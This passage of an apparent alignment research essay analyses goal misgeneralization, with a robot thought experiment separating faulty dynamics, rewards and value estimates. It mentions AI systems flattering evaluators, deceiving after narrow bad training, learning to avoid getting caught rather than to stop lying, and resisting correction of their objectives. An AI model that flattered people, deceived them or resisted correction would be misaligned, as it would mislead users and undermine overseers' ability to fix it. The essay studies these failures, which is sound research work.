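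Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, scores improved significantly on none of ten selected tests, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. The trained model refused in 23.9 percent of its responses on the alignment tests, versus 13.2 percent for the model it was compared with, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests where neither model refused.

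These results count against the idea that alignment training teaches only local habits. They don't show that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because the study didn't measure how both decline under the same shift. Many of the tests may depend on a common tendency towards honesty, as the researchers acknowledge, so they may be more like the training data than they appear. The tests also measure only behaviour, so, like CoinRun, they can't show whether a failure would come from the model's knowledge or its objective.

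Bad behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice and deceived people in unrelated situations. They then trained their own models to give bad medical advice. After this training, scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning but by only 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial traits. Because the first model had less training overall, the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general. Learned objectives, including wrong ones, may therefore generalize quite well, which makes the choice of training objective more important.

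A recent version of the pessimistic argument concerns this choice. General ability improves the score in almost any training environment, even a faulty one. A model that practises programming on a task with a broken test still learns something about finding bugs. But an error in the reward for good behaviour can make training select the wrong objective from the start. If human judges slightly prefer flattery to honesty, a fully honest model gets less reward than one that flatters them. The helpfulness experiment fits this view, because the same conversations did not significantly improve alignment without a reward aimed at it.

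The argument also applies after training. A capable model that has learned a faulty method of converting currencies may detect that its accounts don't balance and correct the method. If it has learned the objective of flattering people, it can detect that too, but it will evaluate that objective by its other objectives, and no failed prediction will force it to change the objective.

An agent that wanted to have the values its designers intended could provide the missing correction itself, but training would first have to instil that wish. Results from the OpenAI study are somewhat encouraging, since scores for openness to correction rose along with those for the other traits tested. However, these scores come from conversations, and Soares predicts that such habits will last until a system is capable enough to see what it would gain by resisting correction, and will then fail.

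## Whether component failures support that argument

At first sight, the experiments on individual components support the alignment argument. If the transition model represents an agent's knowledge, and the reward predictor or value estimate represents its objective, then KataGo and the edge-of-reach agents look like small examples of the predicted failure, because they acted badly even though their dynamics were exact.

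This inference assumes that the transition model corresponds to knowledge of the world, and that either the reward model or the value function corresponds to the objective. It also assumes that the transition model fails later than the objective under the same shift, and that findings from small agents apply to large systems.

### How well the parts match knowledge and objectives

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts states with a learned transition model and scores them with a learned reward model. A better transition model would probably make this agent more competent in new conditions. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement can increase the harm, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider such an agent potentially more dangerous than one that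 causes accidents through incompetence, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The planner in this example has no value estimate, so its knowledge and its objective are in separate parts. Other agents mix the two. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that propose intermediate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A false estimate can make such an agent incompetent, because the agent misjudges what it can do. The same error can also make the agent favour a target it should have rejected. According to the thesis, correcting these estimates should therefore reduce both kinds of failure.

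A value estimate can even contain a map of the environment. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a way to recover dynamics from a trained value function. The corridor with cells A, B and C illustrates the principle. Moving right from B has an action value of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9, so the next state must have a value of

$$\frac{0.9-0}{0.9}=1$$

Only C has that value, so the move must lead to C. This inference works if the environment is deterministic and different states have different values.

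### Three robots that earn nothing

Suppose three robots each have to carry a parcel to an addressee on the third floor. Handing it to the addressee earns a reward of 10, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each robot plans five moves ahead using a transition model, a reward predictor and a value estimate. In each robot, one of these components is wrong and the other two are exact. No robot learns during the test.

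- Robot D has wrong dynamics. Its model predicts that the lift goes to the third floor, but the lift is out of order. The robot presses the button until its shift ends.
- Robot R has a wrong reward predictor, which predicts 10 for handing the parcel to anyone. The robot gives it to the first person it meets.
- Robot V has a wrong value estimate, which puts the mailroom at 20. The addressee is seven moves from the mailroom, so its true value is 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3. The robot drives to the mailroom and stays there.

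All three robots lose the same amount of return. Robot D fails through incompetence, since it scores plans correctly and would take the ramp if its model were right about the lift. Robot R competently pursues the wrong goal. Its dynamics model is already exact, and planning further ahead wouldn't stop it from giving the parcel away.

Robot V is harder to classify. It correctly predicts that each moment in the mailroom earns nothing, but it expects a large reward later. If it planned to the end of its shift, it would predict no reward for waiting and would prefer to deliver the parcel, so its error looks like a false belief. But when it plans only five moves ahead, it returns to the mailroom from anywhere nearby and drives around obstacles to get there, just as it would if the mailroom were its goal.

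Robot R's classification is also less certain than it seems. A reward predictor predicts something about the world, namely how the designers will score an outcome. If Robot R kept learning from rewards, its prediction would be a false belief like Robot D's, and a few unrewarded handovers could correct it. The prediction functions as an objective because the planner uses it to choose actions and nothing changes it. Whether a part counts as knowledge or as an objective therefore depends partly on how the agent uses it and on what can still correct it.

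### Value as a prediction and value as a goal

Byrnes defends the view that learned values are goals. *My AGI Threat Model* describes a possible future AI that resembles both MuZero and, in Byrnes's view, the human brain. It has a world model, a planner and a value function, all of which keep learning. The planner searches for plans that lead to outcomes the value function assigns high value, so those outcomes are the AI's goals. The reward affects these goals only by training the value function.

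Byrnes adds that the two functions take different inputs. People can like football because it is a concept in their model of the world, but they can't like a pattern of sensations they have never conceived of, even if they would find it rewarding. They can also like the idea that the universe is infinite, although the brain's reward system presumably has no way to evaluate it.

A reader objected in the comments on *My AGI Threat Model* that value and reward are supposed to differ. If an agent earns rewards for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. According to the reader, the value function is aligned with the reward if it solves the Bellman equation, which for an agent that acts optimally is

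$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

On this view, dynamics and reward determine the correct values, and Robot V has got them wrong. An agent with the right $P$ and $R$ and enough computing time could calculate $V$ without any new information.

Byrnes accepted that the essay should compare the value function with the expected sum of rewards instead of the reward itself, but still thinks of the value function as a messy utility function that the reward signal edits from time to time. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person puts on their shoes to go buy candy. On the first few trips, the person imagines eating the candy. After many trips, putting on the shoes becomes a habit because the brain has stored the expectation that something good will follow.

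Suppose the shop then closes. If the person imagines the whole trip, they stay at home, but if they act on the stored value, they still get ready to go. Both sides of the debate can accept this description. The stored value is a prediction that the agent could in principle recalculate, but until it does, it acts on the old one. Value errors therefore resemble errors of knowledge most when an agent plans far ahead, and resemble wrong goals most when it acts from habit, as Dreamer does.

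Byrnes also suspects that the human brain has no built-in distinction between things it values for their own sake and things it values as a means. If an AI worked the same way, an outdated value could persist as a goal after its original purpose had disappeared.

### KataGo and the edge-of-reach agent

KataGo resembles Robot V with a much longer planning horizon. When it rates a lost position as winning, it makes a false prediction about who will win, and a search that finds the capture corrects it. KataGo lacks competence in one kind of position because it fails to detect a danger there. It doesn't steer towards losing its stones or any other outcome that competes with winning. Although KataGo is one of the clearest cases of a value estimate failing with exact dynamics, it gives the alignment argument little support.

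The edge-of-reach agent fits the argument better. It headed for an arbitrary state whatever the reward was, and because it acted directly from its policy, it had no search that could expose the mistake. However, it went wrong during training, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. Its only competence was also just moving across a plane. Correcting a prediction fixed the agent without any change to the reward, even though it had looked as if it was pursuing a wrong goal.

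### Why behaviour can't identify the faulty part

Someone watching Robot D might conclude that its goal is to press lift buttons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such an explanation always exists in environments with finitely many states and actions. The paper calls a wrong transition model exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies, so that π is better in reality but π′ is better in the model. In every such case, some wrong reward function also makes π′ look better under the true dynamics.

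The proof is short. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these counts. Now define a new reward as the difference between the two policies' counts:

$$R'(s,a)=d_{\pi'}(s,a)-d_{\pi}(s,a)$$

Under this reward, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by

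$$\sum_{s,a}\left[\,d_{\pi'}(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\,\right]^2$$

which is positive because the two policies have different returns in reality and so can't have the same counts.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a wrong reward can produce behavior that no error in the dynamics could. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at every step. The true reward is 1 for the first button and 0 for the second, but the agent has learned the opposite, so it always prefers the second. A false belief about what happens after a press couldn't explain this preference, because the true reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

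The invented reward $R'$ explains only one reversed comparison, and it may be an implausible goal. The result still matters for goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues define by low reward and goal-directed behaviour. An agent whose only fault is its transition model could meet both conditions. For example, a robot might take the shortest route from anywhere in the building to a ramp that is no longer there. Researchers therefore have to measure the dynamics separately before attributing the failure to the objective.

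### Whether dynamics fail later

The experiments with exact dynamics can't show that dynamics fail later than values, because they gave the dynamics no chance to fail.

CoinRun has a similar gap. Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin was in a random place, then counted how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. They counted these goal failures on the changed levels, but they counted capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck, on the training levels. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much capability the agent lost under the shift.

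*AnyGoal* (2026) provides direct evidence against assuming that dynamics last longer. The benchmark changes the goals of tasks commonly used to test world models. Each position and action in the new tasks occurs in the training data, but the combinations are rare when an expert performs the original task. For example, a model trained on pushing a block into place did badly on Avoid-T, which requires only familiar movement in two dimensions. Several types of model failed in this way in several environments.

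The learned dynamics could become unreliable in these tests even though the physics stayed the same and only the goal changed. MuZero's errors on unlikely actions have a similar cause. So what an agent learns while pursuing one goal may be too narrow for another. AnyGoal doesn't compare these errors with those of a learned objective, so it doesn't establish the opposite order either.

In theory, an agent can have a correct model of the world and a wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma about two objectives that have the same best policies in every training situation. In some new situation, however, every policy that is best for the second objective is very bad for the first. If training can produce any capable agent that does well on the first objective in training, it can produce one that has a correct model but pursues the second objective.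 The lemma gives no probability for this outcome.

Training data can also leave the dynamics ambiguous. If the lift worked throughout training and its light was always green, a robot can't tell whether the lift always works or works only when the light is green. The lemma doesn't rule out such problems, because it assumes the agent is capable in new situations. An argument that objectives fail first must also explain why ambiguity about them is more common or lasts longer.

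### How each error gets corrected

Differences in correction could supply that reason. Suppose the three robots can now learn after deployment, but the designers no longer send any rewards.

Robot D may correct its model after one failed attempt to use the lift.

Robot V can correct itself without any reward from outside, because its own reward predictor correctly gives 0 for waiting in the mailroom. With a step size of 1, each update replaces the mailroom's value with

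$$V \leftarrow 0 + 0.9\,V$$

After eight updates, the value falls from 20 to 8.6. A five-move plan towards the addressee ends two moves from the handover, in a position worth 9, so the robot leaves the mailroom. Planning to the end of the shift would have solved the problem immediately.

Robot R cannot find out that the handover earned 0. Further training on its own predictions makes its values agree with the wrong reward, so it pursues the wrong goal more consistently and may start to plan longer routes towards the nearest stranger.

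*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, also by Byrnes, describes the same asymmetry. Byrnes uses the word "desires" for both the value function and the learned reward model. An agent can imagine a sequence of events, notice that its values and predicted rewards are inconsistent, and change one to match the other. But only the external reward signal can systematically direct its desires towards particular things in the world.

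Even if the rewards continue, they may not correct a wrong goal. If an AI gets a negative reward each time someone catches it lying, the rewards fit both "don't lie" and "don't get caught". Byrnes also points out that once a desire predicts the rewards accurately, no prediction errors remain to change it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give some evidence that old goals can persist after further training. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to find a different object. The agents still preferred features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share those features. In these runs, each training maze contained only one object, so the agents never had to choose between the old goal and the new one during training.

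*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that doesn't require designers to know the wrong goal in advance, but it assumes that they can train the agent in levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and that the reward is reliable there. The paper acknowledges that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. According to *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), using a learned world model to supply the missing rewards gives the agent an incentive to exploit the model's blind spots, and evidence from the real environment has to keep the model accurate.

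A capable agent might also resist having its objective corrected. Byrnes compares this to people who leave their phone across the room so they won't be tempted to look at it. They arrange their future rewards to protect their present goal of getting work done. An agent seldom has a similar reason to protect a false belief about a lift, because an accurate dynamics model is useful for almost any goal.

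This asymmetry supports the alignment argument better than the component experiments do. It would matter even if dynamics, rewards and values all failed equally often in new conditions, because reward errors would last longest. But it doesn't apply to every value error, because an agent with a correct reward predictor can repair its values by planning or further training.

The argument also assumes that the agent keeps learning. Byrnes considers this practically unavoidable for a general AI. The reader who commented on the essay disagreed, arguing that reinforcement learning was moving towards training on fixed data and that large language models could pick up new tasks from their input. If an agent's weights no longer change, errors in its dynamics model can last as long as errors in its objective, except where the agent can infer the true dynamics from recent observations.

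### Systems without separate parts

Byrnes's agents have a world model and a value function that programmers can locate in the computer's memory, even if they can't interpret what is there. A typical language model has no such division, because its knowledge of the world and whatever objectives it has are spread through the same network.

Richens and colleagues' results suggest that a sufficiently competent language model acting as an agent would contain accurate information about its environment. But information inferred from an agent's choices isn't a separate component that researchers can replace with a true one, so they can't use oracle substitution in its usual form.

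A partial alternative is to test knowledge and behaviour separately. For example, if a model recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, evaluators can ask it in a separate question whether the combination is safe. If it answers correctly, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the advice, although the model may have failed to use what it knew. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or is concealing it.

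It is also unclear how far results from small agents apply to large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the agent that ran past the coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization. It also describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but not at giving correct answers. The report presents this as a badly specified goal, because the feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing.

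Some findings don't even carry over from one small agent to another. The agents trained by Brown and Young tended to follow the shape of their original goal more than its colour, which fits a known tendency of convolutional image networks. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line mostly followed colour instead, although both studies used PPO. The general finding that training can leave the objective ambiguous is more likely to apply to a language model than any prediction about which objective the model will learn.

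### What a supporting experiment would need

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question, but none seems to both test an agent for goal misgeneralization and measure its learned dynamics separately. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, but their agents had no transition model. AnyGoal tests the dynamics but not a learned objective.

Researchers could run the CoinRun test on an agent that plans with a learned transition model, reward predictor and value estimate. The training reward would have to be correct, with the coin always at the end of the level. They would then move the coin and have to confirm that the transition model's error stays low, not only on the path the agent prefers but also on the other plans it considers and on those that lead to the coin.

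A theorem by Lu and colleagues suggests how low the error should be. Suppose the best possible agent reaches a goal with probability $p$, and the tested agent reaches it less than $1-g$ times as often. A wrong transition model can make this behaviour look at least $1-\delta$ times as good as the best only if it misstates some transition probability by more than

$$\frac{(g-\delta)\,p}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

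where $n$ is the greatest depth of the goals. With $p$ = 0.9, $g$ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and $n$ = 10, the limit is about 0.019. If every transition probability in the agent's model were closer to the truth than that, wrong dynamics couldn't make its behaviour look nearly optimal for the intended goal. Researchers could check this in a small grid world, though hardly in a game with images.

They would also have to decide in advance what counts as failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the usual formal definition of goal misgeneralization specifies goal-directed behaviour but not how low the reward must be to count as failure.

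To show that the agent competently pursues another outcome, researchers could name that outcome, such as reaching the end wall, and test whether the agent achieves it in many new layouts. They could also use Brown and Young's method to check whether the agent's preferences are consistent. Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were right for 89.7 percent of those pairs, which suggests fairly consistent preferences.

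The researchers could then distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong value estimate by replacing components in turn. They would first recalculate the values from the agent's own transition model and reward predictor. If the agent now went for the coin, its value estimate had been wrong, as in Robot V. If it still ran past the coin, they would supply the true reward and recalculate the values again. If the agent then went for the coin, the reward predictor was at fault, as in Robot R.

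Even this result would show only that an agent's knowledge can still work after its objective fails when a coin moves. To test whether this is generally true, researchers would also have to leave the coin in place and change gravity or the obstacles. These changes have no common scale of size, so researchers would need to try a range of each and record which parts fail and how often.
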